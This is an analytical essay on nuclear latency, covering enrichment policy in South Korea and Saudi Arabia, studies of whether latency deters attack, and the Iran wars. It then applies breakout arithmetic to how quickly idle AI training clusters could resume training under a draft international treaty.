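South Korea has more than two dozen power reactors but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, and its 2015 agreement with the United States requires American consent for either activity. South Korean politicians have long complained that the United States gave Japan consent in advance but refused to do the same for South Korea.

The American position shifted in November 2025, when the United States said in a joint fact sheet, issued after a summit between President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung, that it supported a process that would lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This support was subject to American law and to the existing agreement, which runs until 2035. It did not amount to consent to a plant, and the two governments left the size, ownership and location of any plant for later talks.

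South Korea has civilian reasons like Japan's for wanting to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Its cooling pools are filling, and it imports all its enriched uranium, some of it from Russia. The evidence on intent is more mixed. Polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans favour their country having its own nuclear weapons, and in January 2023 then-President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that it might acquire them if the North Korean threat grew. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium in undeclared experiments. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has said that South Korea will not build nuclear weapons.

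Even an enrichment plant sized for a single large reactor would cut South Korea's breakout time to weeks, and a plant for its whole fleet would be many times larger. Reprocessing would take longer to have an effect because South Korea would have to build the plant first, but the plutonium it then stored would have the same short conversion time as Japan's.

Saudi Arabia has a weaker commercial case for enrichment and has been more explicit about weapons. It has no power reactor, so an enrichment plant would at first have no domestic customer. But its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich its uranium and sell it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". No Japanese prime minister has said anything comparable about Japan's own plans.

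In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared that they had completed negotiations on civilian nuclear cooperation. The declaration did not settle the question of enrichment. According to press reports in February 2026, the Trump administration had told Congress in a document that cooperation could include enrichment and reprocessing, with extra safeguards. Saudi Arabia had not accepted the Additional Protocol when the negotiations ended. Without it, the IAEA could not give the same assurance about undeclared activities in Saudi Arabia that it gives about Japan.

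An agreement that allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium would also affect the United Arab Emirates. In 2009 the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for American cooperation, and it now runs four power reactors on imported fuel. Its agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

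## Statistical studies and the Iran wars on whether latency protects a country

Nobody has attacked Japan in the decades that its breakout time has been zero, but Israel and the United States began two wars against Iran within a year. Political scientists disagree about which case is more typical. Some think that being able to build a bomb deters attack and helps a country win concessions, while others think it attracts sanctions and air strikes. Since 2015, political scientists have tested these claims using records of enrichment and reprocessing plants around the world.

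### How latency could protect a country

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had built reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, discusses this threat in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a chapter of his book *Influence without Arms*. He describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons might use its nuclear plants to deter others.

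A country with nuclear latency can threaten to build nuclear weapons without threatening to use them. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. In 1961, for example, President Nasser said that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Such a threat relies on an implied promise to stay unarmed if others show restraint, because a rival that expects the country to build the bomb anyway has no reason to hold back.

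In deterrence by delayed attack, the country threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. The threat is believable only if the war would last long enough. In deterrence by doubt, the attacker cannot be sure that the country still has no nuclear weapon. Before the ground campaign against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have a nuclear device. He went ahead with the attack, and Iraq turned out not to have one.

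A country can put the same pressure on its friends. In 1973, before joining NATO, Spain showed US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study concluding that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a request for more American protection. He also quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, who said in 2004, while head of the IAEA, that a smart country would develop only the capability to build a bomb, and that this was "the best deterrence".

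### How latency could provoke an attack

Each of these threats is weaker because the punishment would come late. An invader might win before the bomb is ready, or destroy the plants that would make it. Leaders may also care less about a danger that would arrive after they leave office. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought weaponless deterrence required a "long-sighted wisdom" that it would be imprudent to count on.

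A country that carried out the threat and built a bomb could also face sanctions and lose allies, so a rival might not believe that it would do so over a minor dispute.

A rival that sees enrichment or reprocessing plants as the start of a weapons programme may prefer to attack before the programme succeeds. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. Allies may object too. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn its government that its whole security relationship with the United States was at risk.

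A plant can have both effects at once, for example by making one neighbour more cautious while convincing another that it must strike soon. Researchers therefore need to know how often each effect outweighs the other, and under what conditions.

### What the Nuclear Latency dataset counts

Earlier researchers estimated latency from a country's general industrial strength, including its steel output and supply of engineers. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted enrichment and reprocessing plants instead. They examined the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and looked for every such plant on which construction had begun between 1939 and 2012, requiring at least two independent sources for each plant.

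Fuhrmann and Tkach's article describes 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. The public version of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), lists 253 plants. About 40 percent of the plants in the article were laboratories, and the rest were split equally between pilot and commercial plants. In their analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a country as latent if it was operating at least one plant of any size and had not yet built a weapon.

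Fuhrmann later raised the total to 33 countries and grouped them by capability. In a review of Fuhrmann's book, Lodgaard lists 13 countries that only ever produced laboratory quantities of material, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb but did not build one, and ten that built weapons.

To test whether latency deters attack, Fuhrmann and Tkach added it to an existing statistical model of conflict from 1945 to 2000. Each observation paired a possible attacker with a possible target in one year. The model estimated how likely the attacker was to start a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. With all other factors at their average values, a target with nuclear latency was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute. The effect remained when they accounted for active weapons programmes.

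This is a large proportional reduction in a small risk, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. Many of the disputes are minor. The standard list includes a brief flight by Russian military planes into Japanese airspace in 2006, and Fuhrmann doubts that latency could deter incidents like that. The 40 percent figure is therefore weak direct evidence on whether latency prevents a bombing campaign. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their evidence preliminary and acknowledged that they had found a correlation but could not yet show causation.

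They also found that latent countries were 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for weapons programmes. Later studies have looked to who governs the country for an explanation. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, in *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, find that leaders' characteristics do not affect whether latent countries start disputes. *When personalism matters* (2024; in print March 2026) finds that latent countries under personalist rule, where one leader dominates the government, start more conflicts than other latent countries. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the type of regime matters more than the leader's traits. Neither study shows whether latency protects a country from other countries.

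### The study that found no protection

Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Fuhrmann and Tkach's study two years earlier. It used a different research design and compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. Its results suggested that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

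Mehta and Whitlark applied this to Iran, which had kept its enrichment plant under the 2015 deal. Some critics feared that the plant would make Iran more influential and harder to attack. Mehta and Whitlark expected the plant to do Iran's economy and security more harm than good, and thought this should ease the critics' fears.

The two studies disagree so much that the answer probably depends heavily on how researchers measure latency and which outcomes they choose. Fuhrmann thinks both studies, including his own, asked too broad a question. An average over all latent countries could hide a benefit for some and a danger for others.

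### Whether restraint makes the difference

Fuhrmann therefore separates countries by their apparent intentions. He calls a programme unrestrained if the leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a high national priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to reverse that decision. He counts other programmes as restrained, even if some officials are considering a weapon. He expects latency to help most when a country has an enrichment or reprocessing plant, shows restraint and has much at stake.

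Fuhrmann's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (2024), examines fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign-policy preferences and American troop deployments. In a December 2024 talk, *Influence Without Arms*, he explained the test of foreign-policy preferences, which measures how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in pairs where one country became latent with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups.

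The table gives the voting results for the first six years and his main findings on other outcomes.

| Outcome after a country becomes latent | Restrained programme | Unrestrained programme |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of its foreign policy to a rival's | 8 to 12 percent higher | 10 to 32 percent lower |
| International crises | fewer | less reliable deterrence |
| Rivals building nuclear weapons | less likely | arms races |
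| Preventive attacks on its plants | weaker incentive to attack | significant risk |

Restrained allies of the United States also received more American troops after a few years, presumably because American officials wanted to discourage them from arming.

The voting result is the most precise, but it is far from showing that latency protects a country. A government gives up little by voting with a rival at the United Nations, and one that does so slightly more often may still be willing to bomb that rival. Fuhrmann treats the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. His data record what the latent country was doing, but deterrence depends on what rivals believe about its programme, and even officials in the same government can disagree about another country's intentions.

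### Whether a country can be too close to a bomb

Countries have also tried to use latency to extract concessions from a superpower. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe asks why this worked for some and failed for many others. The country has to convince the superpower that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Getting closer to a bomb makes the threat more believable but the promise less so.

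Volpe told the NPS Foundation that a country's leverage therefore follows an upside-down U as its capability grows. The country has little to bargain with at first, and at high levels of latency few people believe it will stop. Leverage is greatest in between, at a "sweet spot" that Volpe had already described in a 2017 article, *Atomic Leverage*. His book places it at about the point where a country becomes able to produce fissile material, according to New Books Network.

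His evidence is a comparison of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. Case studies can show how officials bargained and why they gave way, but four countries are too few to estimate how much latency raises the chance of a concession.

Fuhrmann disagrees that being very close to a bomb is a handicap, at least for deterrence. He argues that a shorter time to a weapon gives an attacker less chance to prevent it. But he accepts Volpe's point that the country must still persuade others that it does not intend to arm, which becomes harder as fewer steps remain.

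### Why the statistics cannot settle the question

A government that expects an attack has more reason to want the option of a bomb, and it is also more likely to be attacked whether or not it builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant. This can make latency look more dangerous than it is. Latency can also look more protective than it is, because Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have large plants for civilian reasons and are also allies of the United States, so their safety may come from the alliance.

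Fuhrmann compares changes over time, which helps account for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, but cannot fully correct for a threat that appears just as a country builds its plant. If a neighbour becomes more hostile and the government responds by starting to enrich uranium, that hostility might have caused the later conflict even without the plant.

Early attacks can also distort the comparison. Fuhrmann notes that attackers prefer to strike before a nuclear site starts operating, partly because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, when Syria had no known enrichment or reprocessing plant. In the statistics, this is an attack on a country without latency, although Israel attacked to stop Syria from getting closer to a bomb. If attackers often strike this early, the attack rate among latent countries will understate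 the overall risk of pursuing latency.

Owning a plant is also a very crude measure of latency. In the 2015 analysis, Yugoslavia's laboratory would count the same as an industrial plant in Japan, and Iran would have the same score with a breakout time of twelve months as with one of less than a week. In addition, 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret, and a secret plant could deter a rival only if the rival's intelligence agencies found it.

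The strongest evidence comes from only ten countries, those that reached full latency without building a bomb. The models contain many more observations because each country appears once a year for every possible attacker, but Japan's relations with a hundred countries are not a hundred independent tests of whether latency works. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjusted their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair, but this does not account for different pairs that share a country. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) think latency could spread further because non-proliferation rules permit the technology, so more cases may follow.

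### The attacks on Iran

Iran had one of the most advanced latent programmes in history when Israel attacked it in June 2025. Some Iranian leaders had long said the programme protected the country. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbours would understand that attacking it would be "foolhardy".

PISM concluded in March 2026, during the second war, that events seemed to show it was foolish to keep Iran at the nuclear threshold. The capability was supposed to deter Israel, but Israel saw it as a growing threat to its existence. On this reading, Iran would have been safer with less enriched uranium or none.

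Some Iranians drew the opposite lesson, and in autumn 2025 a few publicly called for quickly building a full nuclear arsenal. PISM thought that influential factions might decide that regaining threshold status would not be enough. Supporters of an arsenal could point to North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006 and has not been attacked since. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq and helped overthrow that of Libya, and neither had nuclear weapons.

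North Korea is weaker support for this view than it appears. The United States also decided against bombing it in 1994, when the CIA thought there was only an even chance that it had one or two weapons. Doubt about those weapons may have helped deter an attack, but North Korea also had enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. Nor does a nuclear arsenal deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024.

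American agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, which also complicates the argument that it should have built one. If Israel had discovered the work in that time, it would have had an even stronger reason to attack. Iran would have been safer only if it could have finished in secret and then protected its few bombs from a first strike.

### Why the attack came in 2025

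Breakout time alone does not explain when Israel attacked. More than three years earlier, American estimates were already as short as a week. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had kept growing since then, which may have increased Israel's fear of an Iranian arsenal, but the military situation had changed even more.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israel went to war with several of Iran's allies. By the end of 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets Iran had relied on to deter an Israeli attack. The Assad government in Syria, another Iranian ally, had fallen. Iran and Israel had also attacked each other directly for the first time, and Israeli strikes had damaged Iran's air defences. These events made an attack on Iran easier and less risky.

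These conflicts probably explain the timing of the attacks better than the nuclear programme does, but the programme explains much of the choice of targets. If Israel had attacked only because Iran supported armed groups, it would have had little reason to bomb enrichment halls and kill nuclear scientists. Israel may have had the motive for years and acted when attacking became less risky.

Latency explains less about the second war, because Iran had already lost much of its capability when it was attacked again. Its known enrichment plants were out of action, although one of the war's aims was to deny Iran its remaining highly enriched uranium.

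### What Iran's case does to the theories

Iran's experience gives some support to each of the main theories. Mehta and Whitlark expected latency to bring Iran more harm than benefit. Iran's experience also fits Volpe's curve. In 2015, with a breakout time of two to three months, Iran won relief from sanctions and kept an enrichment plant. Ten years later its breakout time was under a week, and it was in talks with the United States when Israel attacked. But the American president and Iran's military position had also changed, so the shorter breakout time may not have caused the different result.

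In April 2025, two months before the first strikes, Fuhrmann warned that although Iran's technical position was strong, some American and Israeli officials believed the country was determined to build a bomb. This belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for a preventive attack. Iran could still try deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt, but only if it convinced Israel and the United States that enough of its programme would survive a first strike.

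Fuhrmann's warning was accurate, but it also shows a problem with his statistics. American intelligence had found no Iranian decision to build a weapon, so by his own definition the programme was probably restrained. A researcher using that definition would have put Iran among the countries that latency should help. The theory explains the attack only if Israel's beliefs mattered more than Iran's decisions. Those beliefs are hard to measure before an attack, and researchers who look back may infer them from the attack itself, which would make the explanation circular.

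Latency is also supposed to deter attacks because the target might respond by building a bomb. Nearly 18 months after the first strikes, there is no public evidence that Iran has done so, though inspectors cannot see what remains of its programme. Future attackers may conclude that they, too, could strike a latent country without later facing a nuclear-armed one. An Iranian weapon would weaken that conclusion.

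Fuhrmann revisited the question in August 2026, after both wars, in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* He called the path for latent countries "rocky and uncertain" but kept his three conditions. He still considers Germany, Japan and the Netherlands the best placed to benefit, because they can make fissile material and few people suspect them of building a bomb.

### How much one case can change the estimate

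A calculation shows how far Iran's experience should change anyone's view of the statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that a country in Iran's position would face a 5 percent chance of a major bombing campaign each year if latency had no effect. If latency cut that risk by 40 percent, the chance would be 3 percent.

On these figures, the 2025 attack was 0.6 times as likely if latency protects as if it does nothing. Taken alone, the attack is modest evidence against protection. But after its enrichment programme became public in 2002, Iran went 22 years, from 2003 to 2024, without such a campaign. The chance of this is 0.97²², or 51 percent, if latency protects, and 0.95²², or 32 percent, if it does not. The chance of 22 years without a campaign followed by one in 2025 is 1.5 percent with protection and 1.6 percent without, so Iran's record up to 2025 hardly helps to decide between the two.

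The 2026 war is further evidence against the view that latency protects a country, but it is weaker evidence than an unrelated war would be. The same governments were continuing the same conflict, and the first war had shown them what Iran could do in response.

Iran's case is much stronger evidence against the claim that latency is "the best deterrence". If latency reduced the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of the same record up to 2025 would be about 0.1 percent, one-sixteenth of the chance if latency had no effect.

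Israeli and American records of the decision to attack could be more informative than any such calculation. They might show whether officials considered that Iran could build a bomb in response and, if so, why they accepted the risk.

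## Breakout arithmetic applied to idle AI training clusters

Some proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty have borrowed the idea of breakout from nuclear arms control. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a large body of data. The biggest training runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks. If governments agreed to stop such runs but kept the chips, a country could later resume training, much as a country with a fuel-enrichment plant could use it to make weapons-grade uranium.

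*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Data centres could keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues define a breakout as an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Nobody can calculate how long that would take, but the time to complete one large training run is easy to work out.

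### The counterpart of the SWU sum

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Dividing it by the rate at which a cluster works gives the time:

t = C / (N · s · u)

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, and s is the peak speed of one chip. The utilisation, u, is the share of that peak speed that the training run achieves. C corresponds to the separative work needed to enrich uranium for one bomb, and N·s·u corresponds to an enrichment plant's capacity in SWU per year.

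Analysts often count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s do about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

As with Iran's centrifuges, the time needed depends on how far real output falls short of the design figure. It also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the same run would take 12 days.

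The formula gives the minimum time for a training run that goes well. It leaves out the experiments developers need before attempting a new kind of model, although a country repeating a known method could skip most of them. It is also less reliable for very large clusters, because each training step depends on the one before, and the more chips share a step, the more time they spend exchanging results. A million chips would probably need longer than the three days the formula gives.

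### How much compute a 2026 model takes

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The figure includes both the first and later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

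Many outsiders had assumed a higher figure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that days earlier Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. The two figures are compatible, because "most" allows exceptions and other companies may use more. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working guess for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

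The table applies the formula to several of these amounts. Since June, Anthropic has suggested the 10²⁵ threshold for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Scher and colleagues give the figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
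| Limit in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 21 hours |
| Anthropic's suggested threshold for regulation | 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 months |
| Sacks's figure for leading models | 10²⁷ | 10 months |

A country with such a cluster could therefore break the draft treaty's limit within a working day and match the training of most 2026 Claude models within a month.

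### Busy, switched off or in storage

These times are measured from the start of the training run. How long a country would need before it could start the run depends on what its chips were doing during the pause.

Most chips in an idled training cluster would probably be serving users. Running a finished model, called inference, usually uses the same chips as training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies slow AI development by moving chips out of research. In their illustration, research that makes models more capable falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. Truly idle chips, such as spares and racks that have not started work, make up 7 percent in another of their examples.

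To train on a cluster that serves users, the owner has to take the service down and load the training software and data. The cluster also needs fast enough links between its chips. If the owner built it for training, it already has these links, and the switch might take hours or days. The main obstacle is that the owner would lose revenue, and customers would notice the outage and complain.

A switched-off cluster also needs electricity and cooling, and technicians have to find and replace failed parts. If the site is intact, this probably takes days or weeks. Restoring power could take longer, because the chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, and the utility may have since promised that supply to someone else.

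Stored chips need a building, racks, cabling and cooling before they can train a model. A 2024 project suggests how fast a determined owner can provide these. Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips in a former factory in Memphis. According to Nvidia, the project took 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. At that pace, a country with an empty but finished data centre could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations about seven weeks after taking its chips out of storage, and one that also had to fit out the building would need about five months. The xAI team had new equipment and the chip designer's help, so installing old chips from storage might take longer.

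Analysts of the 2015 Iran deal disagreed about whether to count centrifuges in storage. Scher and colleagues avoid that ambiguity by counting surplus and even broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

A company can also postpone a run without changing its hardware. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment, and it could have ended the delay on any day. Chief executive Dario Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

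### What a year of better algorithms does to the sum

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and related it to training compute:

capability = k · ln(F) + b

F is the training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

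After one year, 100,000 chips would need about five days to reach the capability that originally took them 29 days. Alternatively, 17,000 chips could reach it in 29 days.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. The yearly gain is four- or fivefold for two of the Llama families and twentyfold for the third, a result Ho and colleagues regard with some suspicion. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, so after a year the 29 days could be unchanged or as short as 14 hours. Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain, taken from earlier research.

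| Years of progress | Time at threefold a year | Time at sixfold a year | Chips needed to finish in 29 days, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 days | 29 days | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10 days | 5 days | 17,000 |
| 2 | 3 days | 20 hours | 2,800 |
| 3 | 26 hours | 3 hours | 460 |
| 5 | 3 hours | 5 minutes | 13 |

The last column matters more than the shortest times, which no real cluster would achieve. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the yearly gain is sixfold, a group of 16 could repeat a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in a month after about five years. If the gain is threefold, it could do so after about eight years.

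This would probably take longer, for two reasons. First, some improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ operations but three-quarters at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this and assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale, so applying their figure to 13 chips is a large extrapolation. Second, progress would slow if the agreement covered research, since people have to discover the improvements.

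Scher and colleagues would restrict research on frontier methods for this reason, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. But a single discovery can exceed the trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. A secret advance of that size would shorten the breakout time before any inspector knew of it.

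### Where uranium is a good guide and where it is not

The physics of fission determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and rival estimates for Iran differed only by a factor of about two. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train a dangerous AI model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their limit low as a precaution. The training runs in the table of 2026 models differ by a factor of 1,000, and a dangerous model might need more than any of them, or less. The 29 days are the time needed to finish a run of a given size, and the formula can't be used to predict whether the resulting model would be dangerous.

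The computation needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling, while the separative work needed for a bomb has stayed the same. Iran's limit of 5,060 working centrifuges could therefore stay fixed for ten years, but a limit on chips with the same purpose would have to shrink every year.

A finished AI model stores training, much as enriched uranium stores separative work. This makes breakout easier, because a country could train an existing model further instead of starting from nothing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Later training accounted for most of the difference.

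The draft treaty therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models made before the agreement. Our cluster of 100,000 chips would exceed that limit in 42 minutes. Iran could give up its enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, but developers cannot give up published AI models in the same way, because anyone may hold a copy.

AI chips, like centrifuges, have lawful everyday uses. A government can own 100,000 chips or an enrichment plant without planning to misuse either, and the benefits of lawful use make other governments reluctant to demand that the chips or plant be destroyed.

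The sites are much easier to find than enrichment plants. A centrifuge plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year uses about 0.6 megawatts on average, and the 100,000 chips use more than 100 times as much. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate clusters down to about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

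A cluster's activity is harder to observe than an enrichment plant's. Satellites show the building and its cooling equipment, but they can't show whether the chips are answering users' questions or training a new model, since both produce heat. Inspectors can detect a past violation at an enrichment plant from stray uranium particles, whereas a training run leaves behind only data, which the owner can copy elsewhere and erase.

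Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre, and those have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen believe strong auditing could limit the error in a company's account of its computing to about 6 percent. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks. Inspectors face the same difficulty at Japan's reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error can also amount to a significant quantity.

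### Limits on the number and grouping of chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty that leaves AI chips intact may allow too little breakout time. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps both because people benefit from existing AI services, and it relies on inspection and enforcement.

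The simplest way to lengthen breakout time is to own fewer chips. For a run of 10²⁶ operations to take a year, a country could have no more than about 8,000 H100s, and after a year of sixfold progress the limit would be 1,300. So few chips could serve only a small part of present demand. Under the draft, the governing council, at first the United States and China, could cap yearly production so that countries can replace old chips but not build up a surplus. The cap would not affect existing chips, though these last only a few years.

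Governments could also split up the chips they keep. Small groups of chips at separate sites train models slowly, but every extra site needs an inspector, and owners lose economies of scale. The draft instead has governments concentrate nearly all chips. Any group with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, and governments have 120 days to move such groups there. They may not spread their chips over so many facilities that inspection becomes impractical.

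Gathering chips together makes them easier to watch, and easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement, but it also leaves them in the best arrangement for a fast breakout. Scher and colleagues accept this trade-off, which makes sense only if someone would disable the chips in time.

The proposal sets the limit at 16 H100s for several reasons. Under its optimistic assumptions, 16 chips would take a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person owns that many. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though the proposal suggests that governments might have to reduce it to eight.

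The weakness is that someone could combine many small groups of chips. At 40 percent utilisation, 63 groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ operations in a month if they lost no time to slow connections. They would cost about $30 million, which is little for a government, and each would be small enough that investigators would struggle to find it. The draft outlaws such combinations. It counts chips at different sites as one cluster if they work together or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. The memory limit is meant to make secret joint training harder. In practice, slow links would waste much of the groups' capacity, but better methods could reduce the loss.

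### Limits on links, licences and location

Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips in a declared data centre. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow cables can serve users but cannot train a large model efficiently. The limit would also slow inference for the largest models, which run across many chips and need fast links even to answer questions.

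An owner who expelled the inspectors could replace the cables. The limit would then delay the owner only by the time needed for rewiring, just as reconnecting cascades at an enrichment plant takes weeks or months. The limit is also less effective against the later stages of training, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from the successful ones. Producing the answers is inference, which slow cables would do little to prevent.

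A remote licence would build the obstacle into the chip, which would stop working unless an outside authority regularly renewed its permission. The draft includes a related mechanism that would let the governing council switch chips off when it cannot verify how a country is using them. Such a lock could make the breakout time as long as it takes to defeat the lock, regardless of the number of chips.

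No existing lock would withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing one would take two to five years, and they hope that fitting it to existing chips would take another year or two. A government that has openly left the agreement can take its time attacking the lock in its own laboratories. Locks would also put lawful users at risk, because a fault, a hacker or a political dispute could shut down services that hospitals and businesses depend on.

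The draft also requires the council to take active decisions by consensus, which appears to let the United States or China block an order to switch off its own chips. A licence that expires by default would avoid this problem, but it would let either government shut down the other's data centres by refusing to renew it.

Placing the chips in third countries would put them in the same position as Japan's plutonium in Britain and France, which Japan cannot use unless the host country ships it. But the owner of the chips can use them from anywhere over a network, and companies routinely rent computing abroad. A foreign site therefore lengthens the breakout time only if the host controls what the chips do and is willing to cut off the owner. This arrangement makes the owner dependent on the host and exposes the owner's data to it. It also gives the host a large cluster that it could seize for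 its own breakout.

Several of these measures depend on knowing what the chips are doing, and the means of checking are immature. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause on training signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. The draft treaty likewise requires chips to stay off where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Keeping chips off is the easiest state to verify, but it ends the services that were the reason for keeping them, and an intact cluster could still resume training within days or weeks.

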